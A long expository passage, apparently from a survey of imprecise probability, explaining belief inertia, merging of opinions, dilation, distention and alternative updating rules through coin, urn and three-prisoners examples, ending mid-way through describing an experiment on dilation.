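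James Joyce, a leading defender of credal sets, found an exception to the principle. Suppose an urn contains coins of unknown bias, and for every coin with a chance α of heads there is another with a chance 1 − α. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but the symmetry justifies a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, therefore revises the principle so that the credal set must include every probability distribution over the chances that fits all the evidence. The revision changes nothing for a single coin of unknown bias. Every distribution fits, so the interval stays at (0, 1) even after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

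Joyce accepts this result. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes, because learning requires some prior view about what the data would show. This is plausible for the set of all distributions, because someone who takes backwards learning as seriously as ordinary learning has no reason to expect more heads or fewer after a run of heads.

Vallinder replies that Joyce's answer would apply to nearly everything. Before any evidence, the principle allows only a few constraints. One is that if the chance of an event is known to be x, its probability should be x. But this constraint is conditional and doesn't limit how probable each chance is initially, so every contingent claim begins at maximal imprecision. Knowing that a coin is symmetrical would help only someone who also knew that its size and the time of day don't matter, and learning that requires physical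 theories, which also begin at maximal imprecision. Trusting an expert raises the same problem, because it requires knowing that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that a claim would stay maximally imprecise unless the evidence logically settled it. That consequence is unacceptable, since people do learn from evidence that falls short of proof.

Other defenders restrict the initial set. Susanna Rinard argues that a belief should never cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. This works for the fault test, where five positive results raise the lower probability to 0.98 if the engineer's priors run from 0.001 to 0.999. But it fails for the coin, because a beta prior with a moderate guess can still be extremely strong. The prior that gave 0.90 after 1,000 tosses had a guess of only 0.95. Vallinder proves more generally that if the guesses may take any value between two limits, the posterior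 probabilities still cover that whole range after any finite amount of data. To restore learning, the limit has to apply to the sum of a beta prior's two parameters, which is its strength. Vallinder suggests limiting their ratio, but his own proof rules this out, because the ratio determines only the guess.

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that if such limits make the interval for each toss [δ, 1 − δ], nothing in the evidence determines δ. The paper adds that the limits would make a very long run of one side extremely improbable, without any evidence against it. The second objection holds only if the tosses are independent, since a distribution on which the coin always lands the same way could give an endless run of heads a probability of 1 − δ.

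Bradley proposes limiting the strength, as Walley's model does. He distinguishes complete ignorance, in which learning nothing is the right response, from knowing that the evidence consists of tosses of one coin. In the second case, he argues, a person may set a maximum strength according to how much risk of error they will accept. The interval then narrows, but its width depends heavily on the person's attitude to risk. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a maximum strength of 2 gives an interval of 0.499–0.501, while a maximum of 1,000 gives 0.25–0.75.

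The limit also adds assumptions about the coin that no evidence supports. For a beta prior with strength s and guess t, the probability that the first two tosses differ is 2t(1 − t)s/(s + 1). With s = 2 this is at most 1/3, while for a fair coin it is 1/2. So before the first toss, under every prior in the set, two matching tosses are at least twice as likely as two different ones.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found another weakness in Walley's model. Suppose an observer misreads one toss in a million. Someone almost certain that the coin always lands tails could then attribute every reported head to misreading. The set contains priors arbitrarily close to that certainty, so the lower probability of heads stays at 0 whatever the data, and the upper probability stays at 1 for the same reason.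 The original model can learn because it assumes the observer never makes mistakes, so a single head refutes "always tails". With a single ordinary prior, this error rate would make almost no difference.

Piatti and colleagues point out that real observations, such as medical tests, nearly always have some chance of error. They conclude that people need to start with stronger beliefs than Walley's set represents. If the error rates are known and the readings carry some information, limiting how strongly the starting guesses are held and excluding extreme ones is enough for the interval to narrow again. Bradley says that excluding extreme guesses is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning, but it becomes necessary once the observer can make mistakes.

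Philosophers also disagree about what kind of rule could justify the limits. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss, 2020) defends rules that apply to the credal set as a whole. Bradley answers that a maximum strength can be checked for each prior separately, so inertia alone doesn't show that rules for the whole set are needed.

These replies show that inertia is no objection to credal sets in general. It is a strong objection to requiring the set to contain everything that the evidence leaves open, since every set that learns leaves out some of those possibilities. Vallinder draws much the same conclusion. In his view, people could treat the choice of set as partly subjective, which makes it a smaller leap beyond the evidence than choosing one distribution. Or they could keep the wide set and attach a degree of support to each of its members. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses,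 the interval would still be (0, 1), but most of the support would have moved to values near 0.5. (Other proposals change the updating rule.)

### Merging of opinions

People who start with different probabilities often end up agreeing. Suppose one person has a uniform prior for the coin's bias and another has a beta prior with a strength of 10 and a guess of 0.8. Their probabilities of heads are 0.50 and 0.80 before any tosses, 0.50 and 0.53 after 50 heads in 100 tosses, and 0.500 and 0.503 after 500 heads in 1,000.

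In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind, known as merging of opinions. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Both people see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

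max over A of | P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations) | → 0

Here A can be any event, including one about the entire future, and "max" means the least upper bound. If exactly the same events are possible under P and Q, both people should be certain that their opinions will merge.

The condition about what is possible matters because someone who is certain that the coin is fair will still put the probability of heads at 0.5 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, while the person with the uniform prior will put it at 0.70. More tosses won't make them agree, because the first person gives zero probability to every bias except one half.

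People whose probabilities merge can also agree on something false. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, two people with beta priors will both approach 0.5 for every toss. Neither will ever notice the pattern, because both priors ignore the order of the tosses. The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging takes. Two beta priors with a strength of 8,000 and initial guesses of 0.05 and 0.95 still give 0.10 and 0.90 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. It takes about a million tosses, half of them heads, to bring them to 0.496 and 0.504.

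Merging doesn't prevent belief inertia because it sets no limit on how many tosses agreement can take. Any two beta priors eventually agree, and so do all the priors in any finite set, once there have been enough tosses for the slowest pair. The set of all beta priors has no slowest pair, since after a million tosses it still contains priors that carry as much weight as a billion tosses. In Walley's model with s = 2, the probabilities from any two priors differ by at most 2/(n + 2) after n tosses, so the whole set converges at a known rate.

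## Dilation, in which every possible result widens the interval

In dilation, every possible result of an observation widens the interval, whereas a negative result in the fault test narrowed it. I. J. Good had argued that free evidence is always worth having. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld responded by pointing out dilation to him, and he published a reply in 1974. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

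Let A be the event of interest, and let E stand for any one of the possible results of an observation. Write L for lower probability and U for upper probability. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014), in *Demystifying Dilation*, define dilation by the condition that, for every possible result E,

L(A | E) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | E)

The old interval must therefore lie strictly inside the new one, whichever result occurs. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this strict dilation. Their plain "dilation" also covers cases where a result moves one end of the interval outward and leaves the other where it was.

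### The two coins

Suppose coin X is fair, and coin Y has an unknown chance y of landing heads, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The tosses are independent. Someone who has seen both coins reveals only whether they match. The chance of a match is 0.5y + 0.5(1 − y), which is 0.5 for every y. By Bayes' rule,

P(X is heads | match) = 0.5y/0.5 = y

P(X is heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − y)/0.5 = 1 − y

Before the report, every distribution in the set puts the probability that X is heads at exactly 0.5. After a report of either a match or a mismatch, the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. The order is reversed between the two cases, so a distribution that gives 0.1 after a match gives 0.9 after a mismatch.

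| Chance that Y is heads | X is heads, before | After a match | After a mismatch | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The variance falls in every row except the middle one, where it stays the same. If X and Y match, someone sure that Y has a 0.1 chance of heads would conclude that X is probably tails, while someone sure that the chance is 0.9 would conclude that X is probably heads. Both would become much more certain about X, and by the same amount. The distributions all give X the same chance of heads at first, but they differ in what a match implies about X, so after the report they give X different chances of heads.

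Each row also satisfies the martingale property, since the two results are equally likely and the row's two updated probabilities average 0.5. Yet the lower end of the interval is certain to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because it comes from the first row after a match and from the last row after a mismatch.

The initial 0.5 does not show how little the person knows about the two coins together. The probability that X is heads and the coins match is 0.5y, so it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.45. The statistician Constantinos Goutis made this point in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. In his view, dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there.

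An example from Peter Walley is more extreme. A fair coin is tossed twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. Dividing that by 0.5, the probability of heads on the second toss, gives the probability that the first toss was heads given that the second was heads. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss might always copy the first or always differ from it.

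With the two coins, matches are equally likely whatever the value of y, so a thousand reports of matches would leave the interval for Y at 0.1–0.9, and the next report would widen the interval for the next toss of X just as much. Seeing tosses of Y, however, would reduce the dilation. In Walley's model with s = 2, 32 heads in 64 tosses of Y give an interval of 0.485–0.515 for its next toss, and a match on that toss would then widen the interval for X only to that range.

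### No observation can pull in the same end every time

The reverse of dilation would be an observation that narrowed the interval with every possible result. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) prove in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* that, under the generalized Bayes rule, no observation with finitely many possible results can do this. Suppose one distribution in the set gives A its lowest probability. Its probabilities for A after the possible results average out to that same number, so at least one result must leave its probability no higher than before. The lower end of the interval therefore cannot rise after every result, and by the same argument, the upper end cannot fall after every result.

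The interval can still narrow whatever the result. In Walley's model with s = 2, the interval for the probability of heads on the second toss of a coin starts at 0–1. A head on the first toss raises the lower end to 0.33, and a tail lowers the upper end to 0.67, so the width falls by a third either way.

The theorem may not apply to an observation with infinitely many possible results if the set of probabilities lacks its end points. Caprio and Seidenfeld construct an example for an event whose probability lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Every result reduces the interval to a single number inside that range, though the number can be arbitrarily close to 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the result.

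### What dilation requires

The conditions for dilation depend on whether a result is evidence for or against the event. For a distribution p, the ratio

S(A, E) = p(A and E)/(p(A) × p(E)) = p(A | E)/p(A)

is above 1 if E raises the probability of A, below 1 if E lowers it, and exactly 1 if the two are independent. For a match and heads on X, the ratio is 2y, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.8.

Pedersen and Wheeler restate several results that Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved about this ratio. If an observation dilates A, then for every result E, the ratio must be below 1 for any distribution that gives A its lowest probability after E, and above 1 for any that gives A its highest. If the set also includes its limits and all mixtures of its members, some distribution in it must make A and E independent. With the two coins, this is the distribution with y = 0.5.

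So dilation requires doubt about whether a result is evidence for or against the event. The fault test cannot dilate the probability of a fault, because a positive result raises every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Dilation is also impossible if the event and the results are independent under every distribution, since then no result changes any probability. In the two-coin example, X is independent of Y, but X is independent of the match only if y is 0.5.

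*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) extends the independence requirement to two other updating rules, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, for observations with two possible results. Both rules always produce intervals inside those of the generalized Bayes rule, so they can dilate an event only if the generalized Bayes rule does.

Doubt about the direction of the evidence does not always cause dilation. Suppose two experts agree that the coins are independent. The first gives X a 0.3 chance of heads and Y a 0.1 chance, and the second gives them 0.7 and 0.9. The set consists of these two distributions and their mixtures. The interval for X starts at 0.30–0.70 and widens to 0.05–0.95 after a match and to 0.21–0.79 after a mismatch. Both results widen the interval, so learning whether the coins match dilates it. Now suppose the experts give X chances of 0.2 and 0.8 instead,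 with the same chances for Y. A match still widens the interval, from 0.20–0.80 to 0.03–0.97, but a mismatch narrows it to 0.31–0.69.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld give the exact condition for such pairs. Let E be a match, the result that pushes the experts apart, and let γ be the absolute value of p(A and E) − p(A)p(E), which is the same for both experts here. Dilation occurs if and only if γ is larger than the gap between the experts' probabilities for A multiplied by the higher of their probabilities for the other result. For the first pair, γ is 0.168 and the product is 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.136, so dilation occurs. For the second pair, γ is 0.128 and the product is 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156, so it does not. The uncertainty about how the evidence bears on the event must therefore be large compared with the initial uncertainty about the event.

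If the initial uncertainty is small, slight doubt about the model is therefore enough to cause dilation. Suppose someone is 98% committed to a model in which two coins are fair and independent, and lets the other 2% follow any distribution. Statisticians call the resulting set of distributions a contaminated set. The probability of heads on the first coin lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Seeing the second coin widens this interval to 0.48–0.52, whether it landed heads or tails. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if the central model makes the event and the evidence independent, any amount of contamination produces dilation.

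Wasserman and Seidenfeld also prove that dilation is almost unavoidable for anyone who uses intervals and can toss a coin. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.9. Combine rain with an independent event of probability 0.7, so that the probability of both is between 0.42 and 0.63. Then toss a fair coin and consider the event that it lands heads and both occur, or it lands tails and they don't both occur. The probability of that event is exactly 0.5 before the toss, 0.42–0.63 after heads, and 0.37–0.58 after tails. A similar construction works for any interval that excludes 0 and 1. The result is weak as a practical warning because nobody may care about the event that dilates, and they had no measure of how often dilation affects events that people do care about.

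### A failed characterization and its repair

The 1993 results include necessary conditions for dilation and a sufficient condition, but none that is both. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition meant to be both. They claimed that an observation dilates A if and only if, for every result, all the distributions close to the new lower probability have a ratio below 1 and all those close to the new upper probability have a ratio above 1.

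Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show that this is false in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. Their example has two events, A and B, and a set made of two distributions and their mixtures.

| | First distribution | Second distribution | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.250–0.625 | 0.375 |
| A, if B is true | 0.273 | 0.833 | 0.273–0.833 | 0.561 |
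| A, if B is false | 0.923 | 0.056 | 0.056–0.923 | 0.868 |
| B, before | 0.458 | 0.250 | 0.250–0.458 | 0.208 |
| B, if A is true | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.200–0.833 | 0.633 |
| B, if A is false | 0.889 | 0.056 | 0.056–0.889 | 0.833 |

Learning that B is true lowers the first distribution's probability for A from 0.625 to 0.273, so its ratio is below 1, as the condition requires. But 0.273 is still above 0.250, the lower end of the old interval, so the new interval does not contain the old one. The condition compares each distribution's new probability with its own old one, whereas dilation depends on the old interval for the whole set. The experts who began at 0.2 and 0.8 for X are a simpler example of the same fault, because they meet the condition even though a mismatch narrows their interval.

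In Nielsen and Stewart's example, the interval for A widens after either result, but this isn't dilation under the formal definition. A researcher who recorded only widths would count it as dilation.

Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accept the counterexample and observe that learning about A dilates B, although learning about B does not dilate A, as the last three rows of the table show. The ratio S is symmetric, since S(A, B) = S(B, A), so a condition based on S alone cannot determine which event is dilated. They repair the condition by replacing p(A) in the ratio with the lower probability of A when checking the lower end of the interval, and with the upper probability when checking the upper end. The repaired condition is correct for observations with finitely many results, but it is less informative, because a repaired ratio below 1 means only that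 p(A | E) is below L(A), which is nearly the definition of dilation.

The counterexample does not affect the 1993 theorems or an earlier condition from Wasserman and Seidenfeld that is necessary and sufficient for dilation when the observation has two possible results. Nielsen and Stewart credit a referee with noticing that the failed proof in effect dealt with one special case of that condition, in which the same distribution gives A its lowest probability before and after the result.

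### Distention, and how dilation relates to merging

Seidenfeld and his coauthors often contrasted dilation with the merging of opinions. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, argue that this contrast is mistaken because dilation concerns the probability of one event, whereas the merging theorem concerns total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any event. They call an observation distending if every possible result increases the largest total variation distance between distributions in the set.

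The two-coin example has dilation without distention. Before the report, the distributions with y = 0.1 and y = 0.9 already differ by 0.8 in the probability that Y is heads. After a match, X and Y have the same result, so the distributions also differ by 0.8 in the probability that X is heads. The largest difference for any event is still 0.8.

Distention can also happen without dilation. Stewart and Nielsen give one distribution over four states with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and another with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The distance between them is 0.1. Learning that the truth is one of the first two states raises it to 0.167, and learning that it is one of the last two raises it to 0.107, but no observation dilates any event. Both effects occur in a third example, so neither effect implies or rules out the other.

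Dilation is also compatible with merging. The merging theorem can apply to the distributions in the coin example, so they can move further apart on X after one report and still converge given enough evidence of the right kind. Distention is a better candidate for a short-run opposite of merging because it uses the same distance, but the choice of distance matters. In the four-state example, the same evidence brings the two distributions closer together by another standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls from 0.069 to either 0.057 or 0.035. Stewart and Nielsen advise caution in drawing general lessons from either effect.

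### Dilation as data accumulate

Ordinary data often clearly raise or lower a probability, which limits dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The possible biases are divided into ten equal ranges, and the set of priors includes every prior that gives each range a probability of 0.1. One toss dilates only the two middle ranges. The probability that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.5 goes from exactly 0.10 to 0.07–0.11 after a head and to 0.09–0.13 after a tail. For the range from 0.9 to 1, a head raises the probability to 0.17–0.22 and a tail lowers it to 0–0.02. Neither interval contains the original 0.10, so this range does not dilate. With a hundred equal ranges, one toss would still dilate only the middle two, which cover 2% of the possible biases instead of 20%.

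Large samples don't always remove dilation, however. In *Divisive Conditioning* (1997), Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman found that it can remain in the limit for some common sets of priors.

Dilation can occur when estimating an average. Suppose each of n measurements equals an unknown mean plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n. Before the data are collected, the probability that this interval will contain the true mean is exactly 0.95 under every prior, because intervals built this way contain the true mean 95% of the time, whatever its value. In a contaminated set of priors, 90% of each prior is a standard normal distribution and the other 10% can be any distribution. With this set, if the sample mean is 0, the probability that the interval contains the true mean changes as follows.

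| Measurements | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.977 |
| 10,000 | 0.362 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 1.000 |

Other sample means widen the interval too, and those far from 0 widen it more. The lower probability comes from a prior that puts its free 10% on a single value just outside the confidence interval. That value fits the data moderately well however many measurements there are. The normal part of the prior is spread over a fixed range, so less of it lies close to the sample mean as the confidence interval shrinks. The single value therefore gets most of the posterior probability.

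The set still converges on the true mean. The lower probability that the true mean is within 0.1 of the sample mean is 0.41 after 100 measurements and above 0.999 after 10,000, because the noise in the sample mean shrinks while the distance stays fixed. The dilation concerns an interval that shrinks in proportion to that noise, so the data can never rule out values just outside it. Making the interval shrink slightly more slowly removes the problem. If its half-width after n measurements is √(2 ln n/n), then at n = 100 the half-width is 0.30 instead of 0.20 and the lower probability is 0.987, rising towards 1 as n grows.

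## Whether dilation is a fault, and which updating rules avoid it

In the two-coin example, a report on whether the coins match widens the interval for a fair coin from exactly 0.5 to 0.1–0.9, whatever the report is. Roger White argued in 2010 that a theory with this consequence must be wrong. His argument has three premises. Someone who knows that coin X is fair should give heads a probability of 0.5. Under the generalized Bayes rule, her interval will be 0.1–0.9 after either report. And if she knows what she will rationally believe once she has more evidence, she should believe it now. This last premise is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It would require her interval to be 0.1–0.9 before the report, even though she knows the coin is fair.

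### Whether she knows where she will end up

James Joyce replies that the interval leaves out part of the belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the interval for X is the same after either report, but the credal sets differ. Every distribution in one set assigns probability 1 to the coins matching, while every distribution in the other assigns it probability 0. So there is no single state of belief that she is sure to reach, and each distribution satisfies reflection on its own.

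In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that this reply fails and that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with reflection. If Topey is right, defenders of credal sets would have to reject reflection or accept a precise probability in White's example.

Rejecting it for intervals does less harm than rejecting it for single probabilities, because a predictable change in a single probability exposes a person to a certain loss and dilation doesn't. Before the report, she would buy or sell a one-dollar bet on heads for 50 cents. Afterwards, she would buy only at 10 cents or less and sell only at 90 cents or more, so nobody can get her to reverse the first trade at a loss. People can also defer to a better-informed self in other ways. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) proves that people with coherent credal sets do so under a principle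 called S-Trust.

Fischer, in *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*, questions the comparison between earlier and later beliefs. On this view, a person's probabilities at any time depend on a fundamental prior and her total evidence, not on the probabilities she held earlier. The 0.5 and the 0.1–0.9 are then answers to different conditional questions, and neither is a worse version of the other.

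### Whether the report is irrelevant

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a sense that the report has nothing to do with X. In White's own version, someone paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They then write a claim you know nothing about on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim showing. Seeing the claim seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads, yet if you were sure the claim was true, you would know that it had.

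Pedersen and Wheeler think that the famous examples of dilation rely on an ambiguity in "independence". For a single distribution, two events are independent exactly when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For a credal set, learning about one event can leave the interval for the other unchanged even when the events are dependent under some of the distributions. For example, an engineer who allows every prior from 0 to 1 for a fault still has an interval of 0–1 after a positive test, even though the test changed the probability under every distribution except the two that started at 0 or 1. If the critics mean that the report is independent of X under every distribution, there is no dilation. If they mean something weaker, they have no reason to expect the interval for X to stay the same.

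Some of dilation's strangeness does not come from credal sets. In 2015 Hart and Titelbaum suggested that people find it unintuitive to update on any "if and only if" statement, even with precise probabilities. For example, someone with a single probability of 0.9 for heads on Y must raise her probability of heads on the fair coin from 0.5 to 0.9 when she hears that the two coins landed the same way.

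### The price of staying at 0.5

Suppose she keeps X at 0.5 after either report. If the coins match, heads on X is the same event as heads on Y; if they don't, it is the same event as tails on Y. Either report therefore narrows her interval for Y from 0.1–0.9 to exactly 0.5, although neither is evidence about Y's bias. By the reflection principle, she should have put Y at 0.5 from the start. White welcomes that conclusion because he favors the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favors any of them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion because of puzzles like the cube factory can't accept all of his premises.

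*Comparative Opinion Loss*, by Eva and Stern, shows that the difficulty arises even without numerical probabilities. The paper considers only comparisons, such as being at least as confident in one claim as in another. Weak norms for these comparisons are enough to imply that learning can make a person lose an opinion. In the two-coin example, a person is equally confident in heads and tails on X but has no view about which is likelier on Y. Once she learns that the coins match, she must either lose her opinion about X or gain one about Y. Eva and Stern take no position on whether to give up one of the norms, but their result makes it hard to blame dilation on credal sets alone.

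### Paying to avoid free evidence

Dilation can't cause a certain loss, but it can make a person pass up a good bet. Under Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers expected utility, but the theorem assumes a single probability distribution. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) showed that people with credal sets may pay to avoid evidence.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns of ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles divided between them in an unknown way. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins $3 or loses $1. Before the bettor learns which urn was picked, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1. Learning which urn was picked dilates the probability to the whole range from 0 to 1, so the expected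 value could be anything from −$1 to $3.

Whether she now takes the bet depends on her decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, she would refuse it. If she foresees this, she expects $0 from learning which urn it is and $1 from not learning, so she would pay up to $1 not to find out.

Bradley and Steele explain the failure by treating the credal set as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and Mr. White is sure that the second does. For either of them deciding alone, learning which urn the coin picked would be worth $1.50, because they would bet only if it was the urn they thought held the black marbles. Good's theorem therefore holds for each member. But neither controls the committee, and both know that it will refuse the bet once it learns which urn was picked, so they agree to pay not to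 find out.

A more permissive rule excludes an option only if every distribution ranks some other option above it. After learning the urn, she may either bet or refuse, and she can't predict which she will do. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they report that no other decision rule for credal sets does better. They think this is enough to defend credal sets, but the defense is weak because the permission is very broad. In the urn example, their version of the rule forbids paying to avoid learning the urn only when the price exceeds $1.50, which is more than the bet is worth.

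She would lose nothing if she could commit in advance. A fixed plan to bet on black is worth $1 whether or not she learns which urn it is, so the harm comes from reconsidering the bet using the dilated interval.

### Other updating rules

Other theorists blame the generalized Bayes rule. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, and one of their examples, an old puzzle about three prisoners, shows the differences clearly. One of the prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will get parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C has parole, the guard had to name B. If A has it, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows the probability q that he would choose B. So

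P(A has parole | guard names B) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q)

As q goes from 0 to 1, this probability goes from 0 to 1/2. The interval is the same if the guard names C. A's chance was exactly 1/3 before the guard spoke, so the generalized Bayes rule dilates it.

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, divides one upper probability by another instead of updating each distribution. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

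U(H | E) = U(H and E)/U(E), and L(H | E) = 1 − U(not H | E)

The upper probability that A has parole and the guard names B is 1/3, and the upper probability that the guard names B is 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives a new upper probability of 1/2 that A has parole. The new lower probability is also 1/2, because the upper probability that A does not have parole and the guard names B is 1/3, which makes the new upper probability that A does not have parole 1/2. The geometric rule does the same division with lower probabilities, L(H | E) = L(H and E)/L(E), and gives a probability of 0 that A has parole.

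Another approach is to drop the distributions that predicted the evidence badly. The table includes two versions. One keeps only distributions that assigned the evidence at least 60% of the highest probability any distribution assigned it, and the other uses a threshold of 80%.

| Updating rule | A's chance of parole, whichever name the guard gives | How the guard would have acted if A had parole |
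|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0–0.50 | In any way |
| Dempster's rule | 0.50 | Certain to give the name he gave |
| Geometric rule | 0 | Certain to give the other name |
| Keep distributions above 60% | 0.17–0.50 | At least a 0.2 chance of giving that name |
| Keep distributions above 80% | 0.375–0.50 | At least a 0.6 chance of giving that name |
| Ignore the guard | 0.33 | Equally likely to give either name |

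Dempster's rule avoids dilation here but has a worse fault, because it raises A's chance of parole from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. A would sell a one-dollar bet on his own parole for 33 cents beforehand and buy it back for 50 cents afterwards, losing 17 cents either way. Statisticians call this sure loss. It occurs when the new interval lies entirely above the old one after every possible result, or entirely below it after every result. The geometric rule causes sure loss in the other direction. The generalized Bayes rule never causes it, because each distribution's updated probabilities average out to its original one.

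The last column shows the source of the problem. When the guard names B, Dempster's rule assumes he was certain to name B, and when he names C, it assumes he was certain to name C. Each assumption is possible by itself, but no guard could satisfy both. Gong and Meng trace the paradox to this kind of fallacy. They conclude that dilation, its opposite (contraction) and sure loss all reflect a conflict between a rule's assumptions and what the model leaves open. Here the model leaves open how the guard chooses between B and C, and no updating rule can supply that fact.

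### What the alternatives gain and lose

Dempster's rule, however, allows learning from complete ignorance, while Gong and Meng show that the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule do not, no matter how strong the data are. Suppose an engineer knows that a test is right 90% of the time but has no idea how common faults are. Under Dempster's rule, a positive result takes her interval for the probability of a fault from 0–1 to exactly 0.9, and a negative result takes it to exactly 0.1. This is contraction, since every possible result narrows the interval. She still doesn't know how common faults are, so the precision comes from the rule. If one machine in ten has a fault, as in the earlier example, the correct probability after a positive result is 0.5.

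Dropping distributions that predicted badly also helps with belief inertia, which is why the Stanford entry mentions it. In the earlier example of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the beta prior with a guess of 0.95 and a strength of 8,000 gave the tosses a probability about 10²⁸⁰ times smaller than a fair coin would. A cutoff of 15% removes this prior and all similar ones, and narrows the interval from 0–1 to about 0.47–0.53. But the evidence doesn't determine the cutoff. For the prisoners, any cutoff below 75% still dilates A's chance, and any cutoff above 75% causes sure loss. For the two coins, no cutoff has any effect, because every distribution gives a match a probability of 0.5.

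Rules that ignore some evidence keep the fair coin's probability at 0.5. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always used the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but conflicts with Bayesian updating. Grünwald and Halpern proposed deciding, for each hypothesis and each piece of evidence, whether an update is worth making. Pedersen and Wheeler object that this requires second-order probabilities, which are hard to interpret. Selective updating can also be inconsistent. Someone told that the fair coin, X, and another coin, Y, landed the same way might ignore this when thinking about X but accept it when thinking about Y. She would then assign 0.5 to heads on X and 0.1–0.9 to heads on Y, even though she has been told that the results match.

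In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) add credal sets about credal sets. They conjecture that if these include every possible distribution, the highest levels converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. Simulations support the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, the approach leads to one privileged prior, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

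Another option is to keep the generalized Bayes rule but allow only credal sets that don't dilate. Bradley and Steele examine this strategy and one other in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*. In the two-coin example, it would exclude any interval for Y that extends to both sides of 0.5, so even someone who knew nothing about Y would have to rule out either a bias toward heads or a bias toward tails. In their paper on free evidence, Bradley and Steele say that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the generalized Bayes rule. The prisoners example supports this, since dilation there accurately represents not knowing how the guard chooses.

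### Intervals that narrow without evidence

Caprio and Seidenfeld call contraction "constriction". Besides their theorem that limits it under the generalized Bayes rule, they describe ways to narrow an interval without collecting evidence. Suppose two experts give Y chances of 0.1 and 0.9, and in each round both move 30% of the way toward the other. Their estimates become 0.34 and 0.66, then 0.44 and 0.56, and converge on 0.5. Choosing the highest-entropy distribution from the set has the same effect in one step. Forgetting can also narrow an interval. A person whose interval for X has dilated to 0.1–0.9 returns to 0.5 if she forgets the report.

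A narrower interval therefore does not prove that someone has learned anything. The experts have only deferred to each other, and they would have agreed on 0.5 even if Y always landed heads.

### How people respond to dilating evidence

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people behave as if their beliefs dilate. They asked 91 Princeton undergraduates to value a $20 bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colors. In some questions, a computer first displayed a message stating which color was drawn. The message was true if a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition was one color and false if it was the other. This setup matches the two-coin example, with the urn as the fair coin and the bag as the unknown one.

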